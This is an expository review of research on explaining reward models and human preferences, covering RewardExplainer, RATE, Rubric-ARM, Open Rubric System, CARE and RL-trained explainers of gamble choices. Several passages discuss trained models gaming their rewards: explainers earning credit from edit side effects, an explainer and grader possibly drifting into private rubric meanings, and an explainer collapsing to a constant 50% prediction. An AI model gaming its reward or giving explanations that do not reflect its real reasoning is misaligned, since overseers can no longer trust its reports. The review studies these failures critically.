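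Contrastive Explanations, a method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, has the lowest pass rates, between 19% and 23%. It rewrites an answer along each of a fixed list of broad attributes, such as correctness and clarity, and checks whether the reward model's preference changes. In the comparison, GPT-4o picked three attributes from the list for each pair, and He and colleagues tested those as if they were mechanisms. An attribute like "clarity" is hard to add with a small edit. The original method also uses the rewrites to find out which attributes matter, so its low pass rates partly reflect a task it wasn't built for.

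Jiang and colleagues require an edit big enough to change the verdict, while RewardExplainer counts any movement in the right direction. In one example, the reward model scored two answers about predators and prey at 5.125 and 1.445, a gap of 3.68. Adding the three mechanisms one at a time raised the lower score by 1.211, 0.742 and 0.297. Even if those gains added up, they would close only about 60% of the gap, so something else also contributed to the verdict.

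### The prediction test gives the answer away

He and colleagues report a second result that looks more impressive. A grader reads one mechanism and the two answers, shown in random order, and picks the answer that should score higher if that mechanism were the only criterion. On FsfairX, the grader's choice matched the reward model's for 73.56% of mechanisms after imitation and 91.56% after DPO.

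The grader isn't shown the verdict, but the explainer wrote each mechanism after seeing both the verdict and the same two answers. Suppose the explainer sees that the long answer about sleep won and writes "mentions a clinician". The grader will pick the long answer and be counted as correct, even if mentioning a clinician has no effect on the reward model's verdict. Any visible difference between the answers would give the same result, as long as the explainer attributes it to the winner.

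So the 91.56% shows that the mechanisms describe real differences between the answers and get the direction right. It doesn't show that they predict the reward model's verdicts on new pairs, so it isn't comparable with ARGO's 76%, which came from applying a rubric to pairs that weren't used to write it. The grader could also declare a tie, which never counts as correct, so some of the improvement may come from less vague mechanisms. A stricter test would use a mechanism written for one pair to predict the verdict on other pairs where only one answer shows the behaviour.

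A third measure, mechanism quality, has a similar limitation, because a set of mechanisms could earn full marks without naming anything that affects the reward model's scores. GPT-5-mini scores each set from 0 to 2 on whether the mechanisms distinguish the two answers, claim no more than the answers support and get the direction right. The average for Qwen3-4B on FsfairX rose from 1.33 to 1.65.

### When an edit changes more than one thing

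That leaves the editing test as the only real evidence about the reward model, but the explainer was also trained on that test. The final test used a different editing model, GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.4-mini, but the procedure was the same and both editors come from the same developer. If the edits have side effects that change the reward model's score, the explainer can learn to propose mechanisms whose edits have helpful side effects, and it will get credit for them again in the final test.

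Their own examples contain such side effects. In one, the user asks why waves are always on land, and the lower-scored answer ends by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. The editing model was meant to add an invitation for the user to specify the type of wave. It replaced the odd question about the moon with one about which waves the user meant, and the score rose from −4.156 to −1.688. Part of that rise may come from removing the moon question.

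In another case, the question is what colour red and blue make. According to the explanation, the higher-scored answer removes "unnecessary conversational padding and examples", but that answer has a list headed "Examples" with the same two examples as the other answer. The mechanism still passed both tests, presumably because the part about padding was right.

He and colleagues checked how tidy the edits were by having two GPT models grade a sample from 1 to 10. Both averages were above 9, but one of the graders, GPT-5-mini, had written the edits. Random edits to the same answers scored far lower for quality. The paper doesn't report how often a random edit moved the reward in the "right" direction, which is needed to interpret a pass rate of 48%.

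A random edit might pass fairly often. The losing answer may have scored low, and the winning answer high, partly because of accidents of wording. Almost any rewording changes those accidents, so on average it could raise the low score and lower the high one, which counts as a pass.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much leaving out this kind of comparison can matter. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference between the two rates is too small to distinguish from chance, so the first figure alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender. When they added paraphrases to an earlier study of patient demographics and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. They propose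 paraphrasing about as many words as the targeted edit changes and counting only the effect beyond that. He and colleagues could do the same with the answers they already have.

Two of the RewardExplainer researchers later addressed the side effects of rewriting in *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which uses rewrites to locate attributes such as length and confidence inside a reward model. Its training includes a separate term for changes the rewrites have in common, to keep the editor's habits separate from those attributes.

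### Rewriting twice

A correction for one kind of side effect had existed since 2024. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, wanted to measure how much a reward model responds to a given attribute, on average over many answers. Comparing each answer with a rewritten version avoids much of the trouble with correlated features, but language models tend to tidy up as they rewrite. RATE therefore rewrites twice, first to take the attribute out and then to put it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other. For an answer y that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

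$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

where R is the reward, Re(y, 0) is the answer rewritten without the attribute, and the outer Re(…, 1) restores it. Both texts have now been through the editor, so any tidying affects both and drops out of the difference.

Reber and colleagues tried this on a case where they had good reason to expect no effect. They tested whether starting a film review with a vowel changes its score from FsfairX, one of the reward models that He and colleagues later studied. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected the typos while rewriting, without being asked. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to start with a consonant, and still −5.6 when rewritten again to start with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel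 lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Over the whole set, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero as they added more.

On several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects for length than the plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may come largely from the data used to measure it.

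The proof that RATE gives the right average requires that the editor's side effects not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the reward whether or not the attribute is present. Correcting typos probably meets both conditions, but changes in length often fail the first, because adding context to an answer makes it longer and removing context makes it shorter.

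This matters for RewardExplainer because its two tests have a similar weakness. If the editor always polishes the text and polish raises the score, adding a behaviour looks more effective than it is, and removing one looks less effective. Requiring success in both directions therefore gives some protection against polishing, though it also fails some correct mechanisms. It doesn't protect against a side effect that reverses with the edit, such as a change in length. If a reward model scores text only on its length, "Provides additional context" will pass both tests, and DPO will teach the explainer to write more mechanisms of that sort. Rewriting twice doesn't help, because the restored version is longer again. Separating context from length would require a rewrite that adds the context while cutting the same number of words elsewhere, or a control that adds the same number of words but no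 information.

He and colleagues cite RATE but compare each rewrite with the original answer. Applying the correction would require one more rewrite and one more score per test. In the sleep example, the editor would add the advice about a clinician to the short answer, then take it out again, and the reward model would compare those two versions. But RATE's guarantee covers only averages over many answers. For a single verdict, the correction would reliably cancel only side effects that recur in the same form with each rewrite.

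### From single verdicts to general habits

RATE fits better with another use of He and colleagues' explainer. They collected its mechanisms for 100 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and used language models to help group similar ones into 15 general preferences. These include concrete examples, friendly or validating language, explicit statements of confidence, and visible structure such as headings.

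Some entries conflict. According to one, the reward model favours plain answers without digressions, and according to another, it favours answers that go beyond the immediate question. Both may be true of different questions, but the list doesn't specify which, and GPT-5.5 had filtered out the patterns tied to particular tasks or domains. So collecting explanations of single verdicts describes the reward model no more easily than ARGO's search for a single rubric did. The 15 entries would make good hypotheses for RATE, which estimates the average effect of an attribute that someone has named in advance. RATE is also cheap to run. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

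### Training the bias out

He and colleagues also used the mechanisms to repair reward models. For each one, they took 50 pairs and looked for mechanisms that passed both edits on pairs where the reward model had disagreed with the human choice. For RM-Mistral-7B this led to six suspected biases:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details back
- mentioning side topics
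- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The differences can be tiny. In the example of assertive wording, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy".

GPT-4o then wrote each bias into the answers that people had rejected and left the preferred answers unchanged. A second call to GPT-4o removed pairs where the rewritten answer didn't show the bias or the preferred answer was no longer better. This left between 528 and 811 pairs per reward model. He and colleagues mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained each reward model to keep preferring the better answer even when the rejected one showed the bias.

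More training data of any kind might improve accuracy, so they trained a control version on the same total number of ordinary pairs. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the original reward model, the control and the targeted version, in that order. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial tricks, and JudgeBench tests general judgement.

| | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
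|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The targeted version beat the control on both bias benchmarks for all three models. On RewardHackBench, though, the control's ordinary data alone produced more than half of each improvement. The targeted pairs made a bigger difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they accounted for most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. Skywork, which started out strongest, gained only about one point on each bias benchmark. On JudgeBench, RM-Mistral-7B and Skywork ended 1.3 and 0.4 points below their original scores.

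These results support the mechanisms indirectly, since training against a bias the model doesn't have should help little. But padding and overconfident wording are familiar faults in reward models, and a developer could have listed them without an explainer. Liu and colleagues did roughly that as a comparison for their own method. They fine-tuned RM-Mistral-7B on edits to attributes chosen in advance, and its accuracy on another bias benchmark, RM-Bench-Hard, rose from 44.6% to 51.7%. The same training helped their other reward models much less and made one slightly worse. To find out what the explainer contributes, He and colleagues would need a second control, trained on the same number of rewritten answers but with biases taken from an existing list.

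## Rubrics learned directly from human preference labels

ARGO and RewardExplainer both describe reward models, but an explainer can also learn directly from human choices. ARGO's rubrics were less accurate when learned from human choices, but its grader stayed fixed. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, a system that trains the grader along with the explainer.

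Training the explainer and the grader together should give more accurate verdicts, but it also creates a new way for a description to be false. The grader can learn to interpret a rubric's words differently during training, whereas a fixed grader's interpretation stays roughly the same.

### The rubric as a hidden action

Each training example consists of a request, two answers and a label for the preferred one. The explainer sees only the request and writes a rubric, which is a numbered list of criteria. It marks each criterion as a hard rule, which the request states outright, or as a principle, such as clarity. The grader then reads the request, the rubric and both answers, goes through the criteria and picks a winner.

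The data contain no correct rubrics to imitate. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the rubric as a hidden action, a step between request and verdict that nobody recorded and that earns a reward only if the verdict comes out right. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(o = o^{*})\big], \qquad r \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x), \quad o \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid x, y^{(1)}, y^{(2)}, r)$$

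where x is the request, y<sup>(1)</sup> and y<sup>(2)</sup> are the answers, r is the rubric, o is the grader's choice and o* is the label. The explainer π<sub>r</sub> and the grader π<sub>j</sub> have separate weights, θ<sub>r</sub> and θ<sub>j</sub>, but both models work towards the same thing, the share of correct verdicts.

The explainer and the grader both start as copies of Qwen-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and first learn to imitate synthetic rubrics and judgements. They then go through three rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, the grader trains while the explainer stays fixed, and then they swap. The algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at the same example and, as in the basic loop, reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the explainer trains, it writes six rubrics for a request, and the grader judges the pair of responses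 once with each rubric. When the grader trains, it makes seven attempts at judging each pair with one stored rubric, and earns an extra reward for addressing every criterion in the required format.

The labels come from the OpenRubrics dataset, and Xu and colleagues don't specify who gave them. At least some of the data for the imitation stage came from UltraFeedback, a collection rated by a language model. Rubric-ARM may therefore be learning partly from a language model's preferences rather than only from people's.

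### Why the two models take turns

If the explainer and the grader were trained at the same time, each would be adapting to a model that was also changing. Suppose a rubric that favors brevity leads to correct verdicts today. Training makes the explainer write such rubrics more often, but the same update changes how the grader weighs brevity against completeness, so those rubrics may no longer lead to correct verdicts. A wrong verdict also doesn't show whether the rubric or the grader caused the error.

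Xu and colleagues support their schedule with a calculation about the variance of the gradient. Each update rests on a few samples, and the variance measures how much the update would differ if the samples had come out differently. Let p be the probability that the grader is right under a given rubric, and let u be the direction in which a model's weights must move to make the sampled text more probable. For the grader, working under a fixed rubric, the variance is

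$$\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{grader}}) = p(1-p)\,\lVert u_j \rVert^2$$

For the explainer it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{explainer}}) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[p(1-p)\,\lVert u_r \rVert^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(p\,u_r\big)$$

The term p(1 − p) comes from randomness in the verdict and appears for both models. The last term appears only for the explainer, because different rubrics move its weights in different directions.

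Suppose the explainer chooses between two equally likely rubrics. The grader is right 80% of the time with the first and 60% with the second, and the rubrics pull a single explainer weight by +1 and −1 respectively. If the grader's u has length 1, the variance of its gradient averages 0.20. The explainer's gradient has that same 0.20 plus 0.49, the variance between +0.8 and −0.6, for a total of 0.69. Its average push towards the better rubric is only 0.1, so any single update is mostly noise. Xu and colleagues prove that the explainer's variance is larger than the grader's as long as the explainer's gradients aren't too small compared with the grader's.

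This is a reason to stabilise the grader before training the explainer, but it only compares two phases of the alternating schedule. Simultaneous training is plausibly unstable, but these results don't demonstrate it, because Xu and colleagues neither analyse simultaneous training nor report a run of it. The calculation also leaves out GRPO's subtraction of the group's average reward. In the example, subtracting the average of 0.7 would cut the explainer's variance from 0.69 to 0.20.

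Reversing the training order, so that the explainer trained first in each round, lowered average accuracy across ten benchmark scores from 74.8% to 72.4%. About 70% of that drop came from a single test of precise instruction-following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. The reversed order did better on four of the ten scores, in some cases only slightly.

### Accuracy on the benchmarks

The table gives the average of all ten scores and, separately, the score on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preference labels. Rubric-RM is an earlier system by several of the same researchers, whose explainer and grader learned only by imitation. RM-R1-32B is a reasoning reward model about four times the size of either of Rubric-ARM's two models.

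| | Average of ten | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, untrained, as explainer and grader | 58.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, no rubric | 64.9 | 70.3 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.1 | 67.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, rubrics by GPT-4.1-mini | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| RM-R1-32B | 74.0 | 75.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 | 69.8 |
| Rubric-ARM, majority of five verdicts | 76.2 | 71.1 |

Reinforcement learning raised Rubric-ARM's average score 4.7 points above Rubric-RM's, a large gain for models of this size. But half of the ten scores measure compliance with explicit instructions, and for two of those an automatic check decided which answer was better. On HelpSteer3, where people chose the better answer, the gain was 2.8 points. Rubric-ARM's single verdicts there were slightly less accurate than those of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite with no rubric.

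The verdicts are still useful for training. Xu and colleagues trained the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs labelled by Rubric-ARM, and its average on two chat benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 51.7. With Rubric-RM's labels instead, the average rose to 48.6.

### Do the words keep their meaning?

In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues compare their method with expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between guessing hidden variables and fitting a model to the guesses. When such a procedure sorts data into two hidden groups, it can swap the groups' names without changing the fit. Rubrics have the same weakness in principle. If the explainer swapped the words "concise" and "detailed", and the grader learned to read each in the other's sense, every verdict and reward would stay the same, but the rubrics would be false as a human would read them.

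Such a complete reversal is unlikely, because both models start from ordinary English, train briefly and are penalised slightly for drifting from their starting point. The explainer is never given the answers, and the grader gets them in random order, so a rubric can't simply name the winner. A milder shift is easier to imagine. "Presents information in a clear and logical structure" could become a cue that makes the grader favour longer answers, if longer answers usually won on requests of that type.

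The grader may also learn the labellers' preferences in its own weights, so that the rubric hardly matters. Its main reward is for matching the label, whether or not the match follows from the criteria.

One of Xu and colleagues' examples fits this second account. A user asks about the storage software Nextcloud and wants exactly two paragraphs containing the keywords "cloud storage" and "open-source". One answer meets every requirement and the other omits "open-source". Rubric-RM picks the wrong answer and Rubric-ARM the right one, even though both rubrics include the paragraph and keyword rules that decide the case. Rubric-RM's grader miscounted the paragraphs. Xu and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that the grader was confused by Rubric-RM's longer rubric, which has twelve criteria to Rubric-ARM's eight.

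The format reward is also relevant to this question because it encourages the grader to work through the rubric. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.6%, and about three-quarters of the loss again came from the test of precise instruction-following. The other nine scores fell by about 0.6 points on average. The grader may have kept checking the criteria without the reward, because the imitation stage had trained it to and its instructions still required it. Alternatively, its verdicts may not depend much on the checks.

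Xu and colleagues also tested the pair on WritingPreferenceBench, a set of comparisons of creative and practical writing that neither model had trained on. Rubric-ARM was right on 63.2%, against 60.3% for Rubric-RM. This makes it unlikely that the models just memorised quirks of the training requests. But the explainer and grader were still tested together, so the result can't rule out that they share private meanings.

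A more informative test would give Rubric-ARM's rubrics to a grader that never trained with its explainer. If accuracy stayed high, that grader would have to be relying on the ordinary meaning of the criteria. Xu and colleagues already had Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite grade with GPT-4.1-mini's rubrics, so they only needed to substitute their own, but they don't report doing so. They also don't report testing the trained grader without a rubric, or with one written for a different request, which would show whether it relies on the rubric at all. They didn't ask people to judge pairs using the rubrics, or ask labellers whether the criteria matched their reasons.

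### An unmodified grader

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids half of this problem by leaving the grader unchanged. It uses reinforcement learning to improve one general document, the "meta-rubric", which the grader follows to write criteria for any pair of answers, decide which criteria to prioritize and decide which faults to treat as disqualifying.

Experts wrote the first version of the rubric. A language model then proposes edits that add, delete or change a criterion. The grader, Qwen3-235B, applies each edited version to about 2,000 pairs labelled by people, and the reward is the share of its verdicts that match the labels. The editing model receives only this number, not the pairs, which makes it hard to write rules for particular examples. Each round tries 32 edited versions and keeps the best four.

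Most edits make the document worse, and ordinary GRPO can encourage some of these harmful edits because it favors any that score above the average. For example, if the current version scores 80%, most edited versions about 70%, and one 75%, GRPO would encourage edits like the last one. Jia and colleagues instead update the editing model only on the best four of the 32 candidates. They also ran the search without training the editing model, a comparison that the ARGO study lacks. The search soon stopped improving without training but kept improving with it, so selecting good candidates was not enough in this case.

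The refined document raised the grader's accuracy from 85.4% to 90.7% on RewardBench v2, a broad benchmark, and from 74.6% to 82.3% on Chinese comparisons from PPE Preference. The grader's weights and the surrounding instructions stayed the same, so the gain must come from the document's new wording.

The editing model could still have adapted the wording to one grader's peculiarities. Jia and colleagues tried the refined document with several other unmodified graders, which is the closest these studies come to the missing test of Rubric-ARM. Across four benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b averaged 86.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 86.7%, compared with 89.4% for the grader used in the search. Even Qwen3-8B reached 82.6%, so models that had no part in writing the document can use it. It is less clear whether the refinement raises their scores, because Jia and colleagues compare the starting and refined versions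 on only one grader. On RewardBench v2, three other large graders scored between 85.6% and 85.8% with the refined version, about the same as the grader used in the search scored with the starting version. They may be weaker graders, or the edits may have helped them little.

Jia and colleagues marked "obvious label errors" in the PPE comparisons after checking the human labels with several strong language models and human reviewers. This is reasonable for a benchmark of answer quality. But a choice that looks wrong to other models may be the most interesting kind for anyone who wants to learn what the labellers preferred, and setting such choices aside makes a language model's own standards look more like the labellers'.

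### Rewarding the right priorities

Preference labels may not be enough to determine a rubric's weights. If the preferred answer is better on every criterion, it ranks higher under any weighting. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing information for CARE, an emotional support system.

Before each reply in a conversation, CARE's explainer writes a rubric with three fixed dimensions. Cognitive empathy means understanding the user's situation, affective empathy means acknowledging the user's feelings, and proactive empathy means helping the user move forward. The explainer chooses the weights, which add up to one, and the criteria under each dimension. It learns from 2,800 pairs of replies, each judged by three people, with a frozen grader that scores both replies on every criterion. Its main reward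 is

$$r_{\text{pref}} = \sum_{d} w_d\,\frac{1}{|C_d|}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\left(\frac{s^{+}_{d,i}-s^{-}_{d,i}}{0.7}\right)$$

where w<sub>d</sub> is the weight of dimension d, C<sub>d</sub> is its list of criteria, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected replies on criterion i. The function tanh flattens large differences, so one lopsided criterion can't dominate.

Suppose the weights are 0.5 for affective, 0.3 for cognitive and 0.2 for proactive empathy, and each has one criterion. The preferred reply scores 0.7 higher than the other reply on the affective criterion, the same on the cognitive one and 0.35 lower on the proactive one. The reward is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 0.46, or about 0.29.

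A second term, r<sub>align</sub>, concerns the ranking of the weights. An automatic annotator tags the support strategies in the preferred reply, such as paraphrasing or advice, and a fixed table assigns each strategy to a dimension. The dimension with the most tags should have the largest weight, and a dimension with no tags shouldn't outweigh one that has some. The term starts at 1 and loses 0.5 for each rule broken. A third term, r<sub>format</sub>, is 1 if the rubric has the required form and 0 otherwise. The total is

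$$r = r_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{align}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{format}}$$

The tags describe what the preferred reply contains, not why people preferred it. Suppose a user has failed an exam, and two replies each offer three sentences of sympathy, but one also suggests asking about a resit. Even if the labellers choose that reply for its suggestion, the annotator counts three affective strategies and one proactive strategy, so r<sub>align</sub> requires the largest weight to go to sympathy, which both replies offered equally. Counting only the strategies that the rejected reply lacks would better reflect the labellers' reasons.

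On 166 held-out pairs, the preferred reply scored higher under the full system's rubrics in 59.4% of cases, lower in 29.1% and equal in the rest. The preferred reply scored higher in 47.6% of cases with an explainer trained only by imitation, and in 56.4% with one trained without r<sub>align</sub>. Removing r<sub>align</sub> therefore changed the result for about five pairs, too few to show that the term helps. The test also used the same grader as the training.

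After imitation alone, cognitive empathy had the largest weight throughout the conversation. After reinforcement learning on preferences, affective empathy had the largest weight until about the eighth turn, when cognitive empathy overtook it. This agrees with the common idea that people want comfort before analysis. But r<sub>align</sub> ties the weights to the contents of the preferred replies, so the shift from affective to cognitive empathy could partly reflect how chatbots' replies change during a conversation, regardless of what the labellers valued.

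Huang and colleagues did ask fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology to choose among replies from the finished system and two other chatbots. The annotators picked the system trained with CARE 51.5% of the time, about twice as often as either rival. They judged only the replies, so their choices support CARE as a training method but don't confirm that its rubrics describe what people want.

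### Criteria for a request and criteria of a judge

A rubric written for a single request mixes what the task requires with what the judge prefers. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, a user defines war and then asks whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. Rubric-ARM takes its two hard rules from the question: address thumb wars directly and consider both kinds of violence. Its four principles call for accurate definitions, balanced analysis, sound reasoning and a respectful tone, which would suit almost any question. Someone who had never seen a preference label could therefore have written the same rubric. It leads to the answer labelled as preferred because the other answer discusses war in general.

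A general rubric applies the same criteria to every request. If it favours short answers, that preference has to hold across thousands of pairs, so it tells a reader something about the judge. The drawback is that general rubrics can be coarse, as ARGO's are. Jia and colleagues try to combine generality with detail by using a general document to guide the grader, which writes criteria for each pair with both answers in view. When the grader had to write the criteria from the request alone, as Rubric-ARM's explainer does, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 86.2% on RewardBench v2 and from 82.3% to 75.5% on the PPE comparisons. Seeing the answers helps the grader find the differences that matter, but it also lets the grader form a preference first and choose criteria to fit. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

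Comparing rubrics written for single requests could still reveal a judge's tastes. Researchers could have two groups of labellers with known differences, say one that prefers brevity and one that prefers thoroughness, label the same pairs. They would train one explainer on each group's labels and compare the rubrics the two explainers write for the same new requests. Criteria that appear in both sets of rubrics probably belong to the task, and systematic differences would have to come from the labels.

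## Explaining human choices between gambles

Gambles are much simpler to compare than chatbot answers, which differ in too many ways to list. Option A might pay $27 for certain, while option B has a 90% chance of paying $25 and a 10% chance of paying $92. The chooser sees only these numbers. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an explainer on thousands of such problems. The judges it learns to explain are groups of people, and no reward model stands in for them.

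### Theories to compare with

Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about how people choose between gambles, so an explainer's account has rivals. The simplest theory is that people pick the option with the higher expected value, which is the average payout over many plays. Option A is worth $27 and option B is worth 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 92, or $31.70. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed in the 1970s, allows people to value money and probability subjectively:

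$$V = \sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i)$$

Here x is a payout, p is its probability, u is the value the person puts on the payout, and π is the weight the person gives to the probability. If u and π leave their inputs unchanged, V is the expected value.

Writing a theory as a formula shows what a verbal explanation leaves open. For example, saying that people are risk-averse may not be enough to explain why they take the $27. If u is the square root, a common way to represent mild risk aversion, A scores 5.20 and B scores 5.46, so the formula still predicts that people will choose B. Either their aversion is stronger than that, or they take the $27 for some other reason. They may prefer the option more likely to pay more, which A does nine times in ten. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, count this preference among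 the known influences on such choices.

The data come from an earlier project that also involved Thomas Griffiths. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on almost 10,000 problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They paid each participant according to one randomly selected gamble. None of the 21 other well-known theories they tried beat prospect theory, but their own model, the Mixture of Theories, did. It blends two versions of u and two of π, in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles, and it predicted the majority's choice on 84% of problems. Plotting the four functions shows, for example, that one of them exaggerates small probabilities.

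### Rewarding the prediction

The public version of the dataset, *choices13k*, covers 13,006 problems. Zhu and colleagues used 13,102 records for training and 1,462 for testing, and kept repeated measurements of the same problem in the same set. Their explainer is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. They prompt it to act as a "knowledgeable and insightful psychological theorist" and predict what percentage of people will choose each option. The model has to reason step by step before it gives the two percentages, so it is both the explainer, which writes the explanation, and the grader, which makes the prediction.

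The reward depends on how close the prediction comes to the human choices:

$$R = 1 - \lvert o^B - p^B \rvert$$

where o<sup>B</sup> is the predicted share of people choosing option B and p<sup>B</sup> is the actual share. The reward is zero if the two predicted shares aren't valid probabilities that add up to one. A separate bonus of up to 0.5 encourages the model to give one properly formatted prediction, after the reasoning. Nothing rewards the content of the reasoning.

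Suppose 65% of people chose option B in the example above (an invented figure), and the explainer makes three attempts to predict that percentage.

| Predicted share choosing B | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | −0.017 |
| 60% | 0.95 | +0.083 |
| 85% | 0.80 | −0.067 |

The training algorithm is GRPO, which Xu and colleagues also used for Rubric-ARM. In the example with three attempts, GRPO makes the whole text of the second attempt, including its reasoning, more probable and the other two less probable. In the actual training, the explainer made twelve attempts per problem. A sentence such as "many people are tempted by the $92" becomes more common if it tends to appear in attempts that predict well, whether or not it helped the prediction.

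One reason to leave the explanation unrewarded is that training would then do less to encourage pleasing explanations. According to *Truthful or Fabricated?*, training language models on a reward model's scores can make their explanations less faithful, because the reward model also scores how appropriate the explanation is.

But if only the prediction is rewarded, the explanation may have no effect on it. GRPO normally divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the explainer ended up calculating both expected values in the same repetitive way and predicting 50% for every problem. On the gamble above, it would have calculated $27 and $31.70 and still predicted 50%. An even split is the most common human result in the dataset, which may be why the model settled on it. Removing the division fixed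 the problem, while several other reward formulas and a bonus for varied predictions did not.

### Accuracy

The table gives the error on held-out problems. The last column is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

| | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.0694 | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0148 | 12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0144 | 12 |
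| Centaur-style fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 12 |
| Prospect theory with neural networks | 0.0204 | 14 |
| Mixture of Theories | 0.0113 | 11 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the same model to reproduce the human percentages directly, without reasoning. The Centaur-style version, named after a model that predicts behaviour in psychology experiments, is trained the same way, but counts only errors in the percentages. The differences between these two methods and reinforcement learning are not statistically significant. The two psychological models come from Peterson and colleagues, who tested them on a different selection of problems, so the comparison with them is rough.

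The explainer learned to write out its reasoning without losing accuracy. Training it took 80 hours on four graphics processors, compared with about five hours on one for supervised fine-tuning. The same model predicted equally well with no reasoning, so good accuracy is weak evidence for any particular reason in the text.

### What the explanations mention

Even before training, Qwen calculated expected values and discussed people's attitudes to risk. After training, it referred more often to biases and other psychological influences. Zhu and colleagues split the explanations into steps and had GPT-4.1 label the psychological ideas in each. The most common was expected value, with 6,495 mentions, followed by risk aversion with 5,210, loss aversion (disliking a loss more than one likes an equal gain) with 1,676, and the certainty effect (an extra preference for sure outcomes) with 1,453.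 The explanations mentioned prospect theory by name only 113 times.

Zhu and colleagues describe expected value and risk aversion as the dominant forces in explaining the choices, and suggest that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of behaviour. The label counts can't support conclusions that strong. GPT-4.1's instructions gave "Expected Value", "Loss Aversion" and "Risk Aversion" as example labels, and those became the three most frequent. The counts also measure how often the explanations mention a factor, not how much it influenced the choices. The explainer may calculate expected values in almost every answer because that is a natural place to start, whatever people were thinking when they chose.

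Zhu and colleagues also ran a test with planted criteria, which the ARGO study lacks. They kept the gambles but replaced the human choices with the output of a known rule, then trained a new explainer on the modified data.

Under one rule, everyone picks the option with the higher expected value. The explanations soon focused, correctly, on calculating and comparing expected values. Labels such as "rational choice theory" and "all-or-nothing thinking" also became prominent, which fits data where nearly every choice is unanimous. Risk aversion was still the second most frequent idea, though the rule doesn't involve it.

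Under a second rule, people avoided complexity, measured by the number of possible outcomes. Option A in the example has one outcome and option B has two, so two-thirds of people would choose A whatever the amounts. The explainer learned to predict these choices with an average error of about three percentage points. Its explanations mentioned complexity more and more often, but complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th in the ranking of ideas. It was the only correct idea, so the ranking would have misled a reader who didn't know the rule.

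Zhu and colleagues blame the leftover themes on the prompt, which still described the task as predicting human choices. That is plausible, but the real human data came with the same prompt, so its ranking probably contains leftovers too. Comparing the two rankings is more informative than reading either alone. Risk aversion comes second for both the human choices and the expected-value rule, so its high rank for humans is weak evidence about how they choose. Loss aversion comes third for the human choices but 13th for the rule, which makes it more likely that its high rank reflects the human data.

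A third set of choices was generated at random. The explainer predicted 50% every time on this set, and its explanations often turned into gibberish in several languages. No reasoning could improve those predictions, so the reward did nothing to keep the text readable.

### Does the explanation drive the prediction?

To infer people's reasons from a good prediction, we need to show that the explainer's written reasoning produced the prediction and that it matches what influenced people's choices.

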